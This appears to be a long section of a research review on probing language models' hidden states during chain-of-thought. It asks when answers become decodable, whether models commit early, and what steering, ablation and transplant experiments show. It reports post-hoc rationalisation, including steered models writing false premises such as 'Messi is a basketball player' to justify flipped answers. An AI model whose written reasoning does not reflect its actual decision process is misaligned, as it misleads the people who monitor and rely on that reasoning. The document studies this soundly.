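The decision can also become decodable late in a task that doesn't involve counting. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. The paper tests whether linear probes can predict the model's decision from its hidden states at several points.

| Point in the trace | AUROC |
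|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of reasoning | 0.976 |

A classifier given only the words of the conversation scores 0.631, so the hidden states add little for at least three quarters of the trace. The jump could come anywhere in the last quarter, because the experiment tested no points between 75% and the end. The jump may also reflect the text of the trace, which the text classifier is not given. The sample is small (196 examples), and most of the probing used shortened conversations. Full conversations gave a modest signal before reasoning began.

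Unlike parity, which seems to require written reasoning, this decision can be made without it. The original model does more or less need the reasoning. Without it, the model chooses to speak almost every time, including in 99% of cases where it should stay silent. But a version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning scored 0.620 on a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning. A probe could decode the fine-tuned version's decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The late rise therefore reflects how the original model makes the decision.

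Evidence besides the probe also suggests that the models need written steps to solve parity. Their direct answers are no better than guessing, their answers after reasoning are much better, and there is a theoretical reason to expect the difference. The probe also shows that the answer becomes available only when the count is complete.

Reasoning can influence a decision before the decision can be decoded. *Why2Speak* cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning in half and made the model decide at that point, and 28% of its decisions differed from those it made after the full trace. When the reasoning was replaced with neutral filler of the same length, 40% differed. The first half of the reasoning therefore moved decisions toward the final ones, even though the probe could barely predict the final decisions halfway through.

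### Rechecking before and after the count

In one parity trace, Qwen3-32B rechecks its work twice, and only the first recheck changes the answer it would have reached. The task is to decide whether 71270777577717 contains an even or odd number of sevens. The model first copies out only 12 of the 14 digits, then writes "Wait, let me check that again" and goes through all 14. Counting the incomplete copy would have given eight sevens and the answer "even". The full sequence has nine, so the model concludes "odd". It then lists the digits, counts again, and gets the same result.

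The first recheck probably prevented a wrong answer, and it happened before any answer could be decoded. The second happened afterward and only confirmed the answer. Xu and colleagues' results cover the period before the answer is available, so they provide little evidence on whether rechecks like the second one ever matter. They could in principle, because Qwen3-32B gets about 19% of parity questions wrong even after reasoning, and counting all the digits again gives it a chance to catch a mistake.

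The parity table can't show how often this happens. Position 0 is the highest probability after the last digit, so it would hide any drop in the probe's confidence during a recount. Xu and colleagues also don't specify which count they measured when a trace contains more than one. If they measured the first, the average probability of 0.94 for the eventual answer suggests that Qwen3-32B's recounts rarely changed its answer, but if they measured the last, the table contains no information about recounts. Comparing the result of the first full count with the final answer in each trace would settle this without a probe.

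## Telling a decision apart from the option about to be mentioned

An answer probe may be detecting only the option the trace is about to name, which the model can still reject. Han and colleagues tested for this in a November 2026 preprint by fitting two probes at the same positions, one for the next option mentioned and one for the eventual answer. In their first experiments, they could easily decode the next mention but could barely decode the eventual answer. They found the opposite in a reasoning model answering ordinary multiple-choice questions, and could not establish which difference between the two set-ups was responsible.

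### Two probes at the same position

Suppose the television trace reads, "This looks like (B). But 24% is the share of owners, so it must be 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, which is (D)." The model is about to name an option at two points, just before "(B)" and just before "(D)".

| Position | Next mention | Eventual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Just before "(B)" | (B) | (D) |
| Just before "(D)" | (D) | (D) |

Before "(D)" the two labels agree, so a probe that detects only the next mention also gets the eventual answer right. If most positions in a dataset are like this, the probe can score well without learning anything about the eventual answer. We can distinguish it from a probe that detects the eventual answer only at positions where the labels differ, like the one before "(B)".

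Han and colleagues used positions of that kind. Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a synthetic reasoning task with interchangeable candidate answers, about six per question judging by the loss they report for random guessing. They kept traces that ended on the correct candidate but named a wrong one first, and took the hidden state at the token before the wrong name. They then fitted two probes of the same design to these states. Each probe has its own null, which is the accuracy to expect from a probe without real information about its target. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats its null:

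emission gap = (next-mention accuracy − its null) − (eventual-answer accuracy − its null).

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70.

A gap of zero would mean that both probes beat their nulls by the same margin. The interval for the gap is 0.648 to 0.744 in Qwen3.5-4B, and the gap in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.575 (0.514 to 0.632). In Qwen3.5-4B, the next mention becomes decodable at layer 20 of 32, while the eventual answer stays below the detection threshold at every layer, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the result.

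Even the 0.035 excess for the eventual answer may not reflect a decision. The next mention is always wrong at these positions, so a probe that detects it can rule it out. With six candidates, that raises the chance of guessing the answer from 17% to 20%, a gain about as large as the excess. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found a similar problem when testing whether hidden states represent the paths a model does not choose. Once a probe could identify the chosen candidate, it could sometimes infer the target by elimination.

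These runs had thinking mode off, and Llama-3.1-8B is not a reasoning model, so the models wrote an ordinary explanation before answering instead of a long trace with frequent rechecking. The runs also produced too few wrong answers to analyse. There is little evidence beyond DecisionDepth. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult public tasks, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order on a broad set of positions, but the main set had only 61 items, and Han and colleagues had required 150 in advance.

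### Could the probe have detected an answer?

A probe may miss the eventual answer because it is too insensitive. To check for this, Han and colleagues planted an answer signal in the hidden states by adding the embedding of the correct candidate (the vector that represents its name) at three strengths. They refitted the probe for each strength.

| Strength of the planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
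|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.867 |

The probe does better when the added signal is at a tenth of full strength than on the unaltered states, so it can detect answer information. Han and colleagues estimate that any natural signal is weaker than a thirtieth of full strength in Qwen3.5-4B and between a thirtieth and a tenth in Llama-3.1-8B. Those bounds look too precise. In Llama, adding the weakest signal lowered accuracy by 0.023, which suggests that differences of this size are noise, and the Qwen estimate rests on a difference of 0.028.

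The control also covers only one way of encoding the answer. A model that has settled on (D) might represent this in a form unrelated to the embedding of "(D)", and the planted signal doesn't test whether the probe could find that form. Larger probes did no better on the states from before the model wrote any reasoning. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, could fit nearly all of its training examples, but no probe got above 19% on held-out questions, against a null of 18%. This rules out a simple lack of capacity as the reason the probes failed at the start of the text, but nobody ran the larger probes just before the wrong mentions, where the main result comes from.

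In a similar test on MMLU, a probe on a hidden state from the question itself also did not clearly beat guessing. It predicted the eventual option 26.6% of the time, against 25% for chance, yet it recovered 88% of options planted at a tenth of full strength. Boppana and colleagues predicted answers above chance at that stage, but they used much larger models and a probe that reads many tokens.

### The opposite result on a reasoning model

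Han and colleagues then ran the comparison on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, under rules they had fixed before generating the data. This was their third attempt at the follow-up. The first failed a check on shuffled labels. They abandoned the second, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because that model listed the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it mentioned reflected alphabetical order rather than a choice.

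This time they used an attention probe over the whole trace so far, as Boppana and colleagues had. They trained it on MMLU-Redux and tested it on 467 other MMLU questions, keeping both right and wrong answers. They defined the next mention as the first option letter in the following 64 tokens, and scored every position that had a next mention different from the eventual answer.

| Accuracy above baseline | Layer 22 | Layer 31 |
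|---|---|---|
| Next mention | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Eventual answer | 0.628 | 0.576 |
| Difference | −0.398 | −0.403 |

At layer 22, this gives an accuracy of about 90% for the eventual answer and 52% for the next mention. The difference has the same form as the emission gap, so the gap of −0.40 here can be compared with the gap of +0.70 on DecisionDepth.

Follow-up checks suggest that the probe tracks the eventual answer. At positions before any option letter had appeared in the trace, its accuracy was still 0.402 above baseline (0.321 to 0.480). Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have scored only 0.175 above baseline. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it isn't just solving the questions. By contrast, Kirin's probe on the looped model usually picked the correct option when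 the model was about to choose a wrong one.

It is less clear whether the hidden states contain more than the text does. A trace can state the answer in words before it mentions any option letter. If option C is "Canberra", the trace may say "the capital is Canberra" several sentences before it mentions C, and a search for letters will miss this. Kirin used a stricter filter that also caught, for example, the statement in question when it appeared after "therefore". Han and colleagues had no text monitor or text classifier in this experiment, so they can't say how much of the early signal could have been found from the text alone.

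The two targets also differ in difficulty, because the eventual answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Han and colleagues warn against treating the difference in scores as a difference in stored information. The attention probe may also favor the eventual answer. It weights tokens by their hidden states and has no built-in preference for the latest token, where the next mention should be clearest. This suits a target that can be inferred from many tokens, such as the eventual answer, better than one that depends on the current position in the trace. Running a single-token probe at the same MMLU positions would show how much this matters.

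### An incomplete attempt to explain the reversal

Between the two results, Han and colleagues had changed the model, the task, the positions, the probe and the thinking mode. To separate the model's effect from the task's, they tried to run two models on both tasks under the Qwen3-8B protocol.

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Next-mention probes did not train | Eventual answer stronger (exploratory) |
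| Qwen3-8B | Next-mention probes did not train reliably | Eventual answer stronger |

On DecisionDepth, only 2 of the 12 next-mention probes for Qwen3.5-4B reduced their training error. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer finished with a higher training error than it started with, which under the rules meant no results. The single-token probe had decoded the next mention at 0.966 on this task, so the information is clearly present in the hidden states of at least one of the models. The problem is probably the attention probe or its training.

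The MMLU result for Qwen3.5-4B needs a caveat because it too failed a training check, and Han and colleagues wrote a new protocol afterwards. Under that protocol, the difference was −0.356 at layer 19. The average of −0.108 at layer 27 is not very informative, because one of the three runs gave +0.345 after its answer probe failed to train properly.

If the layer-19 figure holds up, the choice of model alone can't explain the reversal, because in Qwen3.5-4B the next mention dominates on DecisionDepth and the eventual answer dominates on MMLU. The remaining possible explanations are the task, the positions, the probe, the thinking mode and a few smaller differences. A simple next step would be to run the original single-token probe on DecisionDepth with thinking mode on, since only one of these would change.

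An earlier attempt to reproduce early decoding also failed. Han and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on MMLU-Redux, using an attention probe that covered 64 tokens instead of the whole trace. A quarter of the way through, the probe predicted the eventual letter 29% of the time, against 27% for always choosing the most common letter, and it reached 92% only at the end. This isn't strong evidence against the original finding, because the probe covered a shorter window and Boppana and colleagues had themselves found that probe accuracy in this model stays flat until late in the trace.

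Just before the 7B model first named a wrong option, the option it was about to mention was again much easier to decode than its eventual answer (79% against 30%). But a probe trained on shuffled next-mention labels still scored 43%, above the 33% expected by chance. Models tend to discuss options in order, so (B) often follows (A), and a probe can exploit this pattern without detecting anything about a choice. Han and colleagues therefore do not count this result as a replication.

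The next-mention confound explains some of the early-decoding evidence less well than the rest. In the "New World Order" trace, the probe stayed on B while R1 went through all the options. A probe that followed the next mention should have moved between options. But this is only one trace, and the published curve shows one reading per step, which could miss brief changes just before each letter. The confound does not directly affect the commitment boundary, because Scalena and colleagues located it using the model's forced answers rather than an answer probe.

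### Swapping the state before a mention

Decoding which option a model will mention next doesn't show whether that mention is related to its eventual answer. To study this in Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-20 hidden state from just before the model named one candidate, B, with the state from just before it named another, C, in the same trace.

| Replacement state | Next mention becomes C | Next mention stays B |
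|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0% | 99.8% |
| From before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Original state plus noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap changed the next mention to C in 70% of 397 items. The effect depends on the candidate's identity, since swapping in a state from another mention of B did not change the text. The eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of items (about two), compared with 0.3% (about one) without a swap.

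Han and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is close to inevitable. The full state just before a name has to carry what the later layers need to write it. The second result is more interesting because it suggests that the model can name a different candidate without changing its final answer. But the traces in the main experiment had all reached the right answer after naming a wrong one, so the model could already recover from a wrong mention. The swap also left the question and all the earlier text in place. Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect, so they don't claim that the answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

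Before the swap, they tried a more targeted intervention, which pushed the state in the direction that most raised the probe's score for a chosen candidate. To test the method, they applied it where the model writes its answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it about the earlier positions.

### Written addition

A decoded answer can belong to the right target without being one the model has settled on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses addition to study this problem, because every intermediate value is known. The study, a preprint from November 2026, covers a single model family. It uses Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which is available at successive stages of training, including after supervised fine-tuning and, at the final stage, after reinforcement learning.

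In the sum 58 + 67, the units add up to 8 + 7 = 15, so the result digit is 5 and a carry of 1 goes to the tens. The tens add up to 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the answer is 125. Dalton trained linear probes to predict the carry into a column and the column's result digit from single hidden states.

| Target and position | Baseline | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
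| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Result digit, end of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Result digit, two-thirds through the reasoning | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Carries can be decoded before the model writes anything, but decoding accuracy falls close to the baseline partway through the reasoning. The result digits can't be decoded at either point. Knowing a carry is far short of knowing the answer, because the two digits being added usually determine the carry on their own. For example, 8 and 7 always produce a carry, and 2 and 3 never do. Only pairs that add to 9 depend on the column to the right.

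The result-digit probe shows how little a failed probe can prove. On 100 two- and four-digit problems, the fine-tuned model got 99% right and the final model 98% without any written reasoning, so both could evidently work out the digits within a few tokens of the position where the probe failed. They may compute each digit only as they write it, or the probes may have had too little data, with at most 192 training problems.

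Dalton then gave these models all or part of their own reasoning for the same 100 problems and asked for the answer.

| Reasoning supplied | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two-thirds | 19% | 17% |
| All of it | 89% | 95% |

So a model that could have answered correctly at the start usually could not when interrupted two-thirds of the way through. To measure when the correct answer becomes stable, Dalton forced an answer after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step in 231 traces on four- and six-digit problems. A trace counts as committed from the first point k at which the forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point that the analysis retains:

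k* = min{k : the forced answer is correct at every j ≥ k}.

If the forced answers are right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the model first gives the correct sum at point 1 but is committed only from point 7, after its last wrong answer. The share of committed traces varied with the training stage that produced the trace and the one that answered. It ranged from 0% to 19% halfway through the trace, from 0% to 44% after 80% of the trace, and from 40% to 84% at the end.

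This measure counts only correct answers, so it misses traces in which the model settles early on a wrong sum. That can explain only a small part of the delay, because about 77% of the traces ended on the correct sum. The interruption is a bigger concern, because a forced answer can be an intermediate value, such as the 12 from the tens column. Dalton accepts that the dip does not mean the model has lost the answer.

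*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution about early forced answers. The study asked the model for an answer at 46,360 points in its traces, using two different wordings at each point. Overall, the two wordings produced correct answers almost equally often, but early in a trace the answer depended on the wording. If a forced answer changes with the wording, it is hard to say that the model already held it.

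Another result from the addition study shows more directly that a model can have an answer available without being committed to it. On ten problems, both models answered correctly without reasoning, but the fine-tuned model reached a wrong sum when it wrote out its reasoning. When Dalton supplied that reasoning to both models, the fine-tuned model gave the wrong sum on all ten problems and the final model on seven. In most cases, the text overrode a correct answer the model could have given at the start.

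Dalton couldn't use the decodable carries to control the answer either. Pushing a hidden state along the probe's carry direction had no more effect on the model's preferred sum than pushing it in a random direction, though the model may use the carry in a form the probe didn't capture.

### What a claim of commitment requires

Both preprints bear on what a probing study should report. The first group of checks concerns whether the eventual answer is decodable at all:

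- **The next mention.** A study should fit a probe for it at the same positions as the answer probe, with a separate null for each, and include enough positions where the two labels differ. Where options tend to come up in a fixed order, the null has to allow for that.
- **The visible text.** A text classifier or monitor should see the same partial trace. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for example, a word-frequency classifier on a trace's first step serves as the comparison for a probe at that step. A search for option letters is not enough.
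- **Whether the probe works.** If it finds nothing, the study should show that it trained properly and can recover a planted signal. Sion found no significant signal even after the positive controls had passed, and still concluded only that this particular test had failed to detect one.
- **Failed runs.** Han and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance and reported the runs that broke down. Without those, the Qwen3-8B result would look like a first attempt, and the missing half of the matched comparison would be invisible.

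Passing all of these checks justifies the claim that the answer is decodable. Claiming that the model has committed to that answer also requires forced answers at every later step, preferably with more than one wording. Dalton recommends comparing probes with the model's own answer probabilities, their persistence through the trace and the effects of interventions. It would also be useful to let the model continue from each point, as Zhou and colleagues did.

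Neither preprint makes the full comparison, because Han and colleagues did not track forced answers and Dalton had no working probe for the answer. Boppana and colleagues collected both answer probes and forced answers on the same traces, so fitting a next-mention probe to their data would be a relatively easy way to find out how much of the early signal remains after accounting for the next mention.

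## Steering, removing and transplanting the decoded answer

A model may not use the information a probe decodes, even if the probe is accurate. To test whether that information influences the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They also need a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's answer.

Nwadike and colleagues tried this with probes for correctness and found almost no effect. Interventions on the answer itself have had larger effects. Researchers have pushed hidden states toward a different answer, removed the component that corresponds to an answer, and moved a state from a reasoning trace into a run without a reasoning trace.

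### Steering toward the opposite answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read a model's answer before the model had written any reasoning, and then reverse it. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. Anachronisms asks whether a sentence puts something in the wrong era, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Logical Deduction asks whether a statement about the order of a few objects fits a description. Social Chemistry asks whether an action is acceptable, and Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

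The probe reads the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues grouped 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, and subtracted one group's average state from the other's:

w = (average state before a "yes") − (average state before a "no").

The more closely a new state points along w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Shuffling the order of the options prevented the probe from succeeding by predicting a letter.

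| Task | AUROC across the five models | Accuracy gained by reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10 to +12 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1 to +3 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7 to +11 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0 to +24 |

The probe tends to do best on tasks where reasoning adds little accuracy, a pattern similar to the contrast between knowledge questions and counting problems in Xu and colleagues' data. But the pattern doesn't always hold. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and also has the highest AUROC.

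On Anachronisms at least, the probe predicts the model's own answers, even when they are wrong. Its AUROC rounds to 1.000. A probe that detected only the correct answer would score about 0.87, because Qwen 2.5 7B gets 13% of these questions wrong after reasoning.

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw.

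A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". At α = 1, the push equals the gap between the average "yes" and "no" states, and the researchers tried strengths of up to 20. They steered the model only on questions it had first answered correctly, at the layer where the probe worked best. As a control, they pushed states equally far in random directions perpendicular to w.

Steering along w was more effective than the random pushes for every model and task. Cox and colleagues plot the flip rate against α and give no overall figure, but *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) summarises it as over half of cases. The flip rate for random pushes generally levelled off at around 50%, as it would if they had left the model guessing. The gap between w and the random directions was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the largest model in each family, mainly because random pushes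 disturbed them less.

### What steering does to the written reasoning

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the reasoning behind the flipped answers for false statements and judge whether the conclusion followed. They emphasise two patterns. In confabulation, the model supports the new answer with a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and draws a conclusion that follows from it. In non-entailment, the statements are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

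The most common result may have been what they call hallucination, in which the reasoning contains false statements and the conclusion doesn't follow even from those. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, which they used to check the judge's consistency, 108 were hallucination, 47 were confabulation and 40 were non-entailment. Hallucination also became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from general damage to the model's reasoning. That explanation fits confabulation less well, because in confabulation the false statement has to support the new answer.

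Steering could change the answer in two ways. In confabulation, it may make the model write a false premise that then leads to the answer. In non-entailment, the text supports the original answer, so steering must have changed the answer some other way. But steering was still active while the model wrote its answer, and may simply have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest turning steering off before the model answers. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would also help, because any effect would then have to come from the text.

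The intervention also never changes the state that the probe reads, because the probe reads the state at the colon and steering starts at the next token. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer if it is added throughout the reasoning. It does not test whether the signal at the colon normally determines the answer, which would require changing the state at the colon alone.

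It is also unclear whether the result applies to reasoning models. The five models were trained to follow instructions, not to write long traces in which they recheck their work. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probes were considerably weaker except on Anachronisms, where AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on Anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly within the trace. Their steering method may also be poorly suited to this model. Either way, the high AUROC on Anachronisms did not mean that the direction could be used to control the answer.

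### A preliminary study of one question

Jo's preliminary study suggests how a model might start out leaning towards one answer and occasionally reason its way to another, though the study does not intervene on hidden states. Every run asks Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car washed. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Of 210 runs under five system-prompt conditions, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving, the correct answer. Nine of those 10 came from the half of the runs with thinking mode on. Thinking had seemed to help much more when Jo allowed only 1,024 tokens, but many of those traces ended before the model gave an answer. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens removed most of the apparent benefit.

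Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Jo asked it whether the model would answer "walk" or "drive". Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo tentatively suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late.

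However, the oracle chose "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving, when the reasoning should already have had its effect. A simpler explanation is that the oracle was responding to the question, since a 100-metre trip suggests walking. Unrelated prompts don't control for this. A better baseline would be a similar question about a short trip that the model reliably answers with "drive".

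The oracle's answers also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. With the start of a recommendation to walk in its input, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when Jo made it choose between the two options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

### Removing the answer direction

Li and colleagues found that their logit-lens readings matched the text on 61.9% of steps. They call a mismatched step "confabulated" if the internal probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02 between neighbouring steps. The term is unrelated to the false premises in Cox and colleagues' experiment. Confabulated steps make up 58% of the mismatches, and Li and colleagues describe them as the model continuing after it has settled on its answer.

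However, the definition does not require the model to have settled on an answer. A step also qualifies if the text has already mentioned the correct answer while the model's internal probability for that answer stays near zero. On MMLU-Pro, the answer tended to appear in the text before the internal signal crossed the threshold. For Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities, all 5,880 mismatches fall into the category. So the 58% probably includes many steps where the internal signal never rose.

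In a closer look at 1,704 of the roughly 98,000 confabulated steps, the internal answer never changed, and its mean probability was 0.85. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability barely moves, so a stable answer is close to guaranteed.

To test whether the internal signal influences the answer, Li and colleagues took d, the direction that the model's output layer associates with the answer token, scaled to length one. They then subtracted the hidden state's component along d at one layer:

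h′ = h − α(h·d)d.

At α = 1, this removes the component completely. They also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported the result for whichever changed the answer's probability most. If the component is 2, it becomes 0 at α = 1, −4 at α = 3 and −18 at α = 10. The larger strengths therefore push the state away from the answer instead of just removing the component.

The table shows how many answers changed from correct to incorrect or vice versa. Each range covers four layers, from halfway through the model to near its end. The 7-billion-parameter models answered 60 questions per benchmark, and the 32-billion-parameter models answered 20.

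| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

The largest effect, 55%, represents 11 of 20 questions at a single layer. Some of the switches reflect broken output. At a strength of 5, one of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ProsQA answers began normally and then repeated fragments of a nonsense word from the puzzle. At a strength of 10, another answer consisted entirely of such fragments. Garbled text like this presumably counts as incorrect.

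Li and colleagues don't report a control with random directions, and such directions flipped many answers in Cox and colleagues' experiment. Also, the output layer uses d to produce the answer token, so suppressing d would make that token less likely even if the model had not committed to an answer early. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that an early commitment influences the answer.

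Li and colleagues ran another experiment that is more informative about the confabulated steps themselves. They kept the rest of the trace but replaced one confabulated step with equally long text from a trace on a different question, then made the model answer. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. It fell by 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step instead, and by 2.1 when they replaced a random one.

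The confabulated steps seem to matter less than others. But replacing any single step did little harm, perhaps because other steps contain the same information, and the experiment did not replace all the confabulated steps at once. On PrOntoQA, a logic task, replacing just one of them lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

They also cut traces short at a confabulated step and got correct answers 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step. However, they chose the confabulated step with the highest internal probability for the correct answer, so an answer forced there is more likely to be correct regardless of what the step contributes.

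### Transplanting a state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a single hidden state from a model's written reasoning can lead it to the correct answer when it answers without writing any reasoning. They gave each of 9,120 questions from 25 tasks to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once to give only the answer. In the direct run, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one from the same layer of the reasoning run, then let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning, up to 400 per question.

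A state is "recovering" if the model answers correctly after the transplant. On average, 17% of states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen. These shares need a baseline, because the models can answer many of the questions correctly without a transplant.

| Task | Llama, no transplant | Llama, recovering states | Qwen, no transplant | Qwen, recovering states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
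| Multistep Arithmetic | 0% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Tracking seven objects | 16% | 8% | 13% | 7% |
| Boolean Expressions | 58% | 47% | 72% | 56% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 64% | 19% | 69% | 51% |
| Average of 25 tasks | 46% | 17% | 52% | 28% |

In both models, transplanting a state led to the correct answer less often than leaving the run unchanged on 23 of the 25 tasks. A typical transplant therefore disrupts an answer more than it supplies one. The exceptions are GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, where the states from the reasoning evidently add something the direct run lacks.

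About 96% of questions had at least one recovering state in Llama, and 97% in Qwen. This is weak evidence when there are only a few possible answers, because the models had around 200 attempts per question. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of choosing the right option, at least one of 200 would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

A correct answer is less likely to be luck on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) repeated the successful GSM8K transplants with a random vector of the same size in place of each state. Only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so the content of the state mattered in most of these cases.

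### What the recovering states have in common

The linear probes identify recovering states nearly as well in Qwen (average AUROC 0.80) as in Llama (0.84). Probes trained on one task also work on others, though less well (0.66 and 0.63 on average). Recovering states from different tasks must therefore share something other than a particular answer. For example, the model might be ready to give an answer or start a calculation in these states.

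Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question from its own reasoning:

d = (average recovering state) − ½ × (average failed state).

Turning the direct run's last hidden state to point along d, without changing its size, raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Both results are higher than the 69% and 77% they reach with written reasoning. The steered models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, about a tenth as many as with written reasoning.

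This method can't be used to answer questions, because choosing which states to average requires knowing the correct answers. Each recovering state in the average had already produced the right answer alone, so the average doing the same is not very surprising. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt, accuracy did not improve.

The failed states could affect accuracy just as much. Turning the direct run's state toward their average reduced accuracy to 9% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. On StrategyQA, where guessing would score about 50%, Llama scored 5%. Some of those failures may be unreadable answers, but the result suggests that the same written reasoning often contains both states that lead to the right answer and states that don't.

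A direction averaged over all the questions in a task should contain little about the answer to any one of them. As expected, it left average accuracy roughly unchanged. But on Multistep Arithmetic, it raised accuracy from 0% to 48% in Llama and from 2% to 44% in Qwen. It probably makes the model write out a calculation instead of answering at once. With the question-specific directions, the models wrote an average of 55 and 66 tokens on this task. So even a successful transplant in arithmetic may work by starting a calculation, without the state containing the result.

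Both models are instruction-tuned, and their written reasoning averages 197 to 245 tokens. Hidden states from a reasoning model's long traces may behave differently.

### Early influence and later influence

Each kind of intervention supports a limited claim. If steering flips more answers than equally large random pushes, the direction can influence the answer. Removing a component can show that the model needed it, if comparable edits do no harm. A successful transplant shows that a state can be enough to produce an answer when the model has no other reasoning to draw on. In the original trace, the surrounding text also affects the answer, which may be why Han and colleagues could change the next option mentioned by swapping a state, but almost never the eventual answer.

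Each of these claims is compatible with later text also influencing the answer. Pushing an early state toward (D) could change the answer, but a later recheck could change it too. Testing the recheck's effect requires changing its text.

Cox and colleagues did something similar with all the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. Separately, they replaced it with a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

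| Task | Answers that changed: ellipsis | Answers that changed: misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Anachronisms is the clearest example of a task where later text can override an early answer. The model's final answer can be decoded almost perfectly before the reasoning begins, and the models rarely need the reasoning to reach it. Misleading reasoning still changed most of their answers.

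On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% when it had to answer without reasoning, yet none of its 50 answers changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. These results are hard to compare because the ellipsis prompt kept worked examples that included reasoning, and Cox and colleagues think this probably made the task easier.

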